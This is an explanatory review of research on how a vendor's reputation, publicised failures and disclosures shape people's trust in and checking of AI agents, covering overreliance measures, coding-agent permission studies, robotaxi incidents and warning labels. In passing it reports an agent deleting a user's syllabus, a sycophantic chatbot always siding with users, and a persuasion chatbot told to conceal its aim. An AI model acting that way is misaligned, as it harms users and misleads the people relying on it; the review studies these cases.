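A company's good reputation makes its agent riskier only if it changes what people do, such as how often they check the agent's work. A traveller who thinks highly of Google may still read every booking confirmation, out of habit or because the hotel gives no refunds. Baltes and colleagues explain that some philosophers connect trust with not monitoring, because nobody can betray you while you are watching them. By that definition, someone who checks everything doesn't really trust the agent. Most automation researchers instead assume that trust is an attitude, in which case only evidence about behaviour can show whether people who trust an agent check it less.

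### Trust and reliance often diverge

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more, and found that the correlation was quite low on average. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. So even direct evidence that a machine works changes people's trust ratings more than their behaviour, and a company's name is weaker evidence than direct experience of the machine.

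*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a somewhat stronger link, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust scale and how often they followed an AI system's advice. Trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. The scale also included questions about whether people intended to rely on the system, so some of the correlation comes from people correctly predicting their own behaviour.

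Trust can also be high without any visible effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. By contrast, the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's made-up facts and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily.

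How often people check a system may depend more on what they trust about it than on how much they trust it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that tracked where people looked while supervising automation. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often, but trust in how it worked or in its purpose was not linked to how often they looked. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that trust in a chatbot's competence predicted whether people relied on it, while the other kinds of trust didn't.

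In most of the experiments and surveys on company names, the name changed people's opinions of an AI system's intentions more than their opinions of its competence. If trust in competence is what leads people to check less, a company's good reputation could raise trust noticeably but reduce checking only a little. This is a guess worth testing, because it combines results from separate studies, none of which gave people an agent to supervise.

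### Measuring overreliance

Research on advice usually records a person's own answer first, then shows the advice and records the final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two common measures. Switch fraction is how often people drop their own answer for the advice. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

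Someone who guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers can't identify overreliance from either measure unless they know that the advice was wrong.

Users often delegate a task to an agent at the start, so they give no first answer of their own. Researchers can instead measure how many actions people approve without review, how long they spend checking or how many errors they miss. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures checking directly by logging the web pages people visit after a chatbot answers them.

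Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer but use it without checking, or check it and still miss the mistake. Counting missed errors avoids much of this ambiguity, but it requires researchers to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them in artificial tasks.

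### How often people let coding agents act alone

Some of the most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Until recently, the agent asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. New users turned off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so in over 40%, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary of the study.

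Anthropic wrote that the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints. Anthropic added that some users may just have got round to changing the settings. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would produce a rise even if nobody's trust had changed. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which isn't obviously worse supervision.

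Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily careless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Their opinion of Anthropic is presumably the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Plans are easier to disagree with than shell commands, and there are far fewer of them.

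Figures like these will soon be even harder to interpret as evidence of trust. Since August 14, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it considers risky. A user who approves nothing by hand may just have kept the default setting.

Everyone in these data knew they were using Anthropic's product, so the data can't show what effect the company's name had. Comparing these data with figures from a second vendor wouldn't isolate that effect either, because the vendors' agents would also differ in defaults, tasks and customers.

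### Errors that supervisors miss

Researchers worried about inattentive supervisors long before AI agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to supervise it but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people complacent, meaning they monitor it less. *How Can I Trust You?* applies this idea to cars that drive themselves under some conditions, where a driver who trusts the system is likely to switch it on and watch the road less.

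Anthropic's article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which couldn't run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

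The real refusal rate is probably higher than 13.6%, because Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Tedium or a run of harmless requests could explain the decline over a session. The testers who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who approve everything quickly.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an independent experiment, examines more closely how supervision fails. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error that the automatic tests didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

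Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet in 65 of the 71 tasks they had gone beyond running the required tests, such as by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. Often these checks couldn't have exposed the error. Rerunning the supplied billing example, for instance, wouldn't reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error and didn't recognise it.

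Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants checked the agent's work on 92% of tasks, but that figure alone makes their supervision look better than it was. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it. Beginners resolved 17% of silent errors and advanced programmers resolved 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

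In both experiments, people missed many of an agent's errors. Neither experiment varied the vendor's name or related missed errors to people's opinions of a company, so they don't show how much trust had to do with this.

People can rely heavily on AI even when they know nothing about its reputation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a right or a wrong answer. When participants weren't told the correct answers afterwards, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less than one that was always right (38%). When they got feedback after each question, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw mistakes. The study tested conversations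 rather than delegated tasks, but if agent users also start out relying heavily, a famous company name can't increase their reliance as much.

### Estimates of an agent's help

Users also misjudge how much AI helps them overall. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of their tasks. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion times by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%, according to a summary quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

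The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 but called its results unreliable because many developers wouldn't take part if they had to do some work without AI (METR, 2026). *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) reports raw estimates of an 18% speedup for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, both very uncertain. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026.

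The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still striking, because they were experts working on their own projects. But the gap concerns speed, not errors. A developer who wrongly thinks AI saves time has a reason to delegate more, but could still check all of its output. METR also didn't test the effect of vendors' names. The developers' refusal to work without AI may be sensible if the tools now help them.

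### What a drop in checking costs

Even if a good name does reduce checking, the harm depends on how well people check. Say an agent does 200 tasks and makes 10 errors, and the user checks tasks at random. If each check has a 90% chance of catching an error, the expected number of missed errors is

10 × (1 − 0.9 × share of tasks checked)

A user who checks half the tasks misses 5.5 errors on average, and one who checks a fifth misses 8.2, or 2.7 more. The table shows the same calculation with the detection rates from the two experiments, which are only rough guides to ordinary use.

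| Chance that a check catches an error | Missed when checking half | Missed when checking a fifth | Extra errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 39% (silent coding errors) | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 14% (dangerous commands) | 9.3 | 9.7 | 0.4 |

When users' checks rarely catch errors, checking less does little extra harm. A company reputation that makes users complacent should therefore do the most harm to careful and skilled users, who would otherwise have caught the errors.

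The effect of checking less also depends on which tasks people skip. If a user checks only the riskiest fifth of tasks and those contain five of the ten errors, 5.5 errors get through, the same number as when checking half the tasks at random. A user who keeps checking payments but stops checking file searches may lose very little.

Less checking may be fine if the admired vendor's agent really is better. When users check half the tasks of the agent that makes ten errors in 200 tasks, they miss 5.5 errors. If they check only a fifth of another agent's tasks, it would have to make fewer than 6.7 errors in 200 tasks for them to miss fewer. That agent would have to succeed about 96.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. Some vendors' agents could differ by that much, but most users wouldn't notice the difference.

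### Other reasons for light checking

Checking takes time, which is sometimes worth more than the errors it would catch. In the example, one task in 20 has an error. If an error costs the user $20 and checking catches 90% of errors, each check saves 90 cents on average. A two-minute check by someone whose time is worth $30 an hour costs a dollar, so that user should skip it even if they know exactly how reliable the agent is. If an error costs $500, they should check every time.

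The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described reasoning this way, and said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Higher stakes don't remove the problem, though. Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When they could earn money for accuracy, they asked for the advice less and answered better, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

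Making checks faster can also make them less effective. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave people different kinds of help in judging data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. People who read explanations written by a language model made quick judgements but were less likely to detect errors. Users may also lack the knowledge to check. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that a difficult task can make people depend more on automation because they doubt themselves, even when its visible errors lower their trust in it.

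Users may often check an agent lightly because the agent itself has given them good results. One interviewee examined an AI system's work at first but stopped after seeing that it did a good job. Checking may fall off quickly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so the size of that drop isn't reliable.

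Sometimes a user's employer decides whether the user reviews an agent's commands. According to Anthropic's article, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee there who stops approving commands may be following company policy despite thinking badly of Anthropic. A vendor's reputation could still influence the managers who choose the software, but a study of individual users' trust would miss that effect.

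### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the vendor's name on an agent and counted the errors people missed. Blanchard and colleagues say that a company's branding may make it harder for users to judge an AI adviser, but call this "understudied". None of the 18 studies in their table varied a company's name.

Experiments on labels other than the company's name come fairly close to testing this. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people trusted accurate AI-written medical answers more if they believed a doctor had given them. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) varied whether financial advice carried a label such as "AI" or "expert", and asked people how much they would rely on the advice. Both studies varied the type of source instead of the company, and neither had people supervise an agent. Morabito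 and colleagues measured how much of a chatbot's wording people copied, but they changed only the description of the model.

A direct test would give all participants the same agent, with the same interface and planted errors, and change only the vendor's name. One group would see the name of a vendor that most people admire, another a vendor with a poor reputation, a third an invented company, and a fourth, as a baseline, no name. Researchers should ask for opinions of the vendors a week or two earlier, among unrelated questions, so that participants don't guess the study's purpose.

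Checking should take time that participants could use for something else, as it does in real life. They could earn a little for each task they finish and lose more for each error they let through. The tasks could include some bookings where an error costs only as much as participants would have earned in the time it takes to check, and others where it costs far more. The researchers would record which results participants opened, how long they looked, which errors they missed and which correct results they rejected. They should also ask separately about the agent's competence and its vendor's intentions, to see whether only trust in competence reduces checking. Running the study over several weeks would show whether any effect of the vendor's name lasts as participants gain experience with the agent.

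The experiment would need to be fairly large. Each person might see one planted error. If people catch 40% of the errors when no company is named and 30% when an admired one is, researchers need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would take 1,400 people, about a third more than Anthropic recruited. Planting several errors per person would reduce that number, but anyone who caught the first would probably look harder for the rest.

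## How failures and incidents change trust

People who have never used Claude may trust it less after reading that it deleted a law professor's syllabus. They may also think less of Anthropic, or of AI agents in general, including those made by other companies. A survey that covers only one of these could miss a fall in trust in the others.

Lowering users' trust can make it less accurate. In the invented example of an agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, hopeful users who see the vendor's name expect 90 successes and wary users expect 78. If an incident (a publicly known failure that did or could do harm) lowers both expectations by 8, the hopeful users expect 82 successes, which is nearly right, but the wary users expect 70, which is further from the truth than their earlier estimate.

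### How much the company suffers

People seem to judge a company less harshly when software makes a mistake than when an employee does. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) tested this in eight experiments and a preliminary study. In the preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment company. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated it about equally whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). When an error had lost customers money, the average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had. An algorithm's error lowered the rating by about 1.0 points, and a manager's by about 1.7.

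The difference also appeared in how much people donated. In one experiment, participants could give some of their $1.50 pay to the World Health Organization through an electronics company whose advertisement had referred to a "Chinese virus". They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people see an algorithm as less able to intend and act than a person, and so hold it less responsible for the harm. If so, the company should lose this advantage when its algorithm seems more human. Four experiments tested that prediction by changing one feature at a time. The table shows the company's average rating after an error, except in the last row, which shows a university's.

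| Feature added to the algorithm or its task | Error by an algorithm without the feature | Error by an algorithm with the feature | Error by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name, "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Learning from past data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Working with customers to choose clothes | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Judging applicants' personalities instead of test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |

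In the first three rows, the feature removed the algorithm's advantage. In the last row, people judged the university more harshly for an algorithm's error than for a person's error.

Many AI agents have several of these features. Claude, for example, has a human name, learned from data and takes instructions in conversation, and some tasks given to agents, such as choosing a pleasant hotel, are partly a matter of taste. Vendors probably can't expect people to judge agents as mildly as they judge ordinary software, although no participant in these experiments read about an algorithm with all four features.

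The ratings also measure how much people like a company, not how well they expect its products to work. Someone might think as highly of Google as before and still expect its agent to get more bookings wrong.

### When one failure counts against all AI

A failure can also make people doubt AI systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments on government services, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

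This seems to happen because people think algorithms are much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same work (4.46). When they read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap in expected mistakes almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

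Everyone in the main experiments read about a failure, so the results don't show how much the failure lowered expectations. Participants might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem in some experiments by telling everyone that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations were wrong on average, but a comparison group that read about no particular failure would have addressed it better.

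Generalising from one agent to another is sometimes reasonable. When two products run on the same model, as ChatGPT and the German university's chatbot did, a failure in one is some evidence about the other. The evidence is weak, though, because agents running on the same model can perform quite differently, as Hardy and colleagues found.

Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a careless vendor might lose little from a failure while its careful rivals lose trust they deserved to keep. That would weaken the argument that fear of losing customers keeps vendors honest. But this conclusion is a guess, because one set measured opinions of the company at fault and the other measured expectations of a different system.

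Another experiment by Longoni and colleagues suggests that naming the company could limit how far the harm from a failure spreads. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to repeat an algorithm's failure (5.14) than another brand was to repeat a brand's (4.21). A headline about "Google's agent" might therefore do less harm to other vendors than one about "an AI agent". However, the finding may not apply to companies whose product is an AI agent, because participants assumed that people had made the brand's decisions and would be less likely to assume that about such a company.

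How a failure unfolds may also affect who gets the blame. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *Robotaxi Service Contradictions* (2026) summarises research by Lixian Qian and colleagues on driverless taxis. When a ride went smoothly but ended badly, such as by arriving late, passengers blamed self-driving technology as well as the operator, but when a ride broke down and still arrived on time, they credited the operator with competence. An AI agent that works with no sign of trouble and then books the wrong night is more like the smooth ride that arrives late.

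### Whether a good name softens the blow

Customers might give an admired company the benefit of the doubt after a failure, or they might be angrier because they expected better. Consumer researchers have found evidence for both.

*Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity* (Dawar and Pillutla, 2000), which used a survey and two experiments, found that when a company's products cause harm, consumers interpret its response based on what they already expected from the company. The same vague statement might reassure a trusted vendor's customers but sound evasive to a distrusted vendor's.

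Purchase data also suggest that a good reputation protects a company for a while. *Weathering product-harm crises* examined when Australian shoppers first went back to buying two peanut butter brands after a severe crisis. Brand loyalty and familiarity were an important buffer, but their protection weakened over time. Rea, Wang and Stoner (2014), in *When a brand caught fire*, likewise conclude that investing in a brand can reduce the damage from such a crisis.

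*The Liability of Good Reputation* analysed US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than others. The penalty was smaller when customers had few equally reputable alternatives. AI agents are available from several well-known vendors, so those vendors may face a similar penalty when their agents fail. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect to its maker's, so an agent's own reputation may matter separately from its vendor's.

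Both patterns can come from ordinary learning. In the earlier Beta model, suppose a user gives an expected success rate of *m* as much weight as *n* tasks. Seeing one more failure then lowers the estimate by

*m* / (*n* + 1)

After one failure, a user who expects a 90% success rate with the weight of 20 tasks lowers that estimate by 4.3 percentage points. A user who expects 60% with the same weight lowers it by 2.9 points, so higher expectations do lead to a bigger fall. But a user who expects 90% with the weight of 200 tasks lowers it by less than half a point. A good reputation can raise users' expectations, which makes the fall bigger, and also make them more certain, which makes it smaller.

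This may be why the results for peanut butter and cars differed. Loyal shoppers had probably eaten the peanut butter for years and held firm opinions of it, whereas a carmaker's reputation also influences people who have never owned one of its cars. A user who knows a vendor's search engine well but has never tried its agent could resemble either group.

An admired company can lose more trust than its rivals after a failure and still be trusted more. After one failure, the user who expected 90% reliability still expects about 86%, while the user who expected 60% expects 57%. When trust falls only slightly, an unlucky news story does less damage to trust that was about right, but trust that was too high also stays too high.

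### Robotaxis after the Cruise crash

Pollsters asked about driverless taxis before and after the taxis had well-publicised accidents. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. A robotaxi from Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, then ran her over. Joshua Bote, a guest on a programme by the broadcaster KQED, said Cruise seemed to have deceived the public and officials about how it handled the crash. California suspended Cruise's permit before the end of the month.

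*Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reports polls of San Francisco voters. The polling firm FM3 ran the 2025 poll. The national figures come from annual surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, as reported in Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and Valerie Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

| Opinion | Before the crash | After the crash |
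|---|---|---|
| San Francisco voters who support driverless passenger services | 44% (September 2023) | 67% (July 2025) |
| US drivers who would trust a self-driving car | 9% (2023) | 9% (2024), 13% (2025) |
| US drivers afraid to ride in one | 68% (2023) | about 60% (2025) |

None of these figures shows a lasting fall in trust after the crash, but a temporary one could easily have gone undetected. The San Francisco polls were almost two years apart, which left time for support to fall and recover. Nationally, only 9% trusted the cars to begin with, so trust had little room to fall. The big change came before the crash, so the crash can't have caused it. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet.

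These surveys also asked about driverless cars in general rather than Cruise, so they can't show whether people blamed the company. Regulators did distinguish between operators. According to The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets*, General Motors took over and "cleaned house" at Cruise, while its rival Waymo won state approval to expand into two more counties.

Opinion in San Francisco may have improved because residents see the cars every day. GrowSF lists familiarity and Waymo's safety record among the likely reasons, and 30% of supporters said the cars were safer than human drivers. Most Americans have much less experience with driverless cars. Batur and Pendyala (2026) report that about one in fourteen adults had taken a driverless ride by early 2026. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found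 that U.S. drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, while coming to trust driver-assistance technology more.

### Waymo's blackout and flood

Waymo has since had incidents of its own. During power cuts in San Francisco one December, hundreds of its cars stopped in intersections because they couldn't handle the loss of traffic lights. In 2026 it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes both incidents and reports a San Francisco Chronicle poll from the month after the recall. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% viewed them negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The GrowSF question didn't allow for mixed feelings, so the drop from 67% to 42% isn't evidence that the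 incidents reduced support.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the Waymo brand worsened during 2026, while their willingness to consider using it rose. Waymo was also reaching new customers, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the incidents. But it suggests that people may think less of a company and still ride in its cars.

Robotaxis are also unusual in having a published failure rate to compare with people's fears. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers, except in Austin. Six in ten American drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, so many people may trust Waymo too little. This is uncertain because AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and people can be afraid without expecting a crash. People in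 Austin may also have reason to be more cautious than the overall figure suggests.

### What a single incident can reveal

One publicised failure is poor evidence of how often a popular agent fails. Suppose a careful vendor's agent destroys a user's files once in a million tasks, and a careless vendor's agent does so ten times as often. If each does ten million tasks a month, the careful vendor can expect 10 of these failures a month and the careless one 100. Journalists will have failures to report from both, so a single story doesn't help users tell them apart.

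The same story about a small vendor is stronger evidence of carelessness. If each agent does only 10,000 tasks a month, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% for the careful vendor and 10% for the careless one. Both are likely to go a month without a disaster (99% and 90%), so a clean record is only weak evidence that an obscure vendor is careful. Users who count news stories without considering how many people use each agent will judge famous vendors too harshly and unknown ones too leniently.

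A single incident can still reveal a new kind of failure. One Waymo car ending up in a creek hardly changes an estimate of how often the company's cars crash, but it shows that the software can drive a car into floodwater. Other cars running that software might do the same in the next flood, so it made sense to recall thousands of them after one event. A human driver's mistake in a flood would be much weaker evidence about other drivers.

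The deleted syllabus is useful to other users in the same way, because it shows that an agent asked to renumber pages can delete the text. Someone who reads about it can make a copy before giving an agent a similar job and still trust it to search for files. Trusting every agent less at every task would be less useful.

### Failures that stay out of sight

A company's reputation can also survive because the public never hears about its failures. Two months before the Cruise crash, San Francisco officials gave a presentation on how driverless cars were affecting emergency services. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) noted that Cruise did not disclose how long incidents took to resolve. Residents had to judge how serious the problem was without that information.

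Uneven reporting can make the safer of two vendors look worse, as when one reports 8 of its 10 incidents and the other reports 5 of its 50. Published incident records help users compare vendors only if the vendors report similar shares of their incidents. Vendors also can't report agent failures that neither they nor their customers have noticed.

Concealment also gives people a second reason for distrust if they discover it. They may already doubt the car's ability because of a crash, and a misleading account of the crash gives them reason to doubt the company's integrity too. They then have reason to doubt everything else the company has published about its safety, including accurate figures.

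### Winning trust back

After a failure, companies often promise closer supervision. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi tested such promises with 368 people who read about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars with faulty cruise control. When an algorithm had caused the fault, people rated the company higher if it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than if it promised more supervision by managers (4.13). When employees had caused the fault, people rated the company higher if it promised more supervision by managers (4.63, against 4.15 for technological supervision).

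Human oversight was more reassuring in an experiment by Longoni and colleagues. After reading that one state's algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits, participants rated mistakes in another state as less likely if a person made the final decision (4.30) than if an algorithm did (5.39). The two results may differ because Longoni's participants predicted errors in a new system, while those in the other study judged the company that had failed.

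A vendor that announces human review of its agent's work could raise customers' trust by more than the review improves the results. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising an agent fixed fewer than half of its silent errors.

Companies can also recover some of their reputation just by choosing their words well. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) first showed 58 Americans a news report about a company's failed chatbot, and the participants did not agree on who was responsible. Another 586 people then read about a fictional airline whose chatbot had failed. The airline always denied responsibility and blamed its customers, but in some versions it also expressed sympathy for them.

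Without sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 when the news report had also blamed customers and 3.46 when it had blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developer. With sympathy, it averaged about 4.3 in both cases. The experiment didn't test an apology, which might have worked better. The sympathy didn't make the chatbot more reliable, so customers who went back to it because of the statement would have had no more reason to trust it than before.

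## Which disclosures bring trust closer to real reliability

Customers learn nothing about their next booking from a sympathetic statement, but they would learn something if the vendor published how often its agent gets bookings wrong, or marked the bookings most likely to be wrong. Researchers call such information "disclosure". Greater caution alone doesn't show that a disclosure works, because cautious users may also reject good results. If an agent gets 95 tasks in 100 right and a warning leads users to reject a tenth of its results at random, then for every 100 tasks they avoid half an error on average and throw away 9.5 good results.

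*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses a stricter standard, that people should be able to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. By that standard, a disclosure works if people rely less on wrong advice and no less on right advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in each of two photographed jars. People answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right about half the time on the logic questions. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

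| Added to the advice | Took right advice | Took wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning only, with the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder led people to take right advice more often and wrong advice less often. With the highlighting or the missing answer, people took less wrong advice but apparently less right advice too. Even the reminder's result is uncertain, because the small rise in taking right advice could be due to chance and there was no clear improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues also compared three additions on several measures, so one success isn't very surprising.

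### General labels and warnings

ChatGPT's users see a warning much like that reminder: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients from written cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that always contradicted their diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

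These students took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance on it. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving or doubling the odds of a change. Because the researchers wrote cases in which either diagnosis was plausible, the trial can't show whether the warning helps people spot wrong advice.

A warning may change what people think of an AI system more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, and others saw a warning that it might validate them when they were wrong,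 either alone or with a note about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both versions of the sycophancy warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. Neither version significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to make amends.

The contrast between opinion and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests, though. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they reduced trust in performance. The true effects could be as large as 0.2 or could be zero, so the experiment rules out a large effect on that belief but doesn't show whether there is a small one.

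Disclosing a chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect than labelling it as AI in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had each participant talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the conversation moved people 12.6 points out of 100 towards the policy. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it moved them 13.1 points. It moved people only 6.3 points when they saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive aim.

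At least 98% of people in every group realised that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so they learned nothing new from the label, though they did from the instructions. A general warning about reliability probably fails too, because most people who use AI have already heard that it makes mistakes. They don't know how often the agent they are using books the wrong night, or on what kinds of trips.

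Neither experiment tested reliability. Ibrahim's chatbot always sided with the user, so a warning couldn't have led anyone to reject good advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so halving its influence brought people closer to the truth only if its arguments were misleading. Their result bears more directly on a vendor's benevolence than on reliability. The nearest equivalent for a booking agent would be a notice that hotels pay for a better place in its results. Vendors have little reason to volunteer that, since people who read the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

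### Accuracy figures and signs of uncertainty

Disclosing an agent's true reliability figure can correct trust in either direction, whereas a warning can only lower it. In the invented example, the true figure would raise the wary users' estimate of the agent's reliability and lower that of the hopeful users who had seen the vendor's name. A warning would make the wary users underestimate the agent even more. People seem to take such figures into account, since stated reliability affected trust in the self-driving car studied by Kraus and colleagues.

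Describing where a system fails may help even more. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read short descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes. The descriptions helped them catch more errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. The vendor of a booking agent, for instance, could tell users that the agent often picks the wrong night when a flight lands after midnight.

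Vendors can't get reliability figures by asking an agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent's stated confidence may mislead users, because agents often judge their own work poorly. They propose comparing stated confidence with figures from repeated tests to see which produces better-calibrated trust, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

An overall figure also can't show which bookings are wrong. Someone who knows that 8% of an agent's bookings contain a mistake still has to check all of them or guess which ones do. Flagging individual results as uncertain could solve this problem, provided the flags appear mostly on the wrong results.

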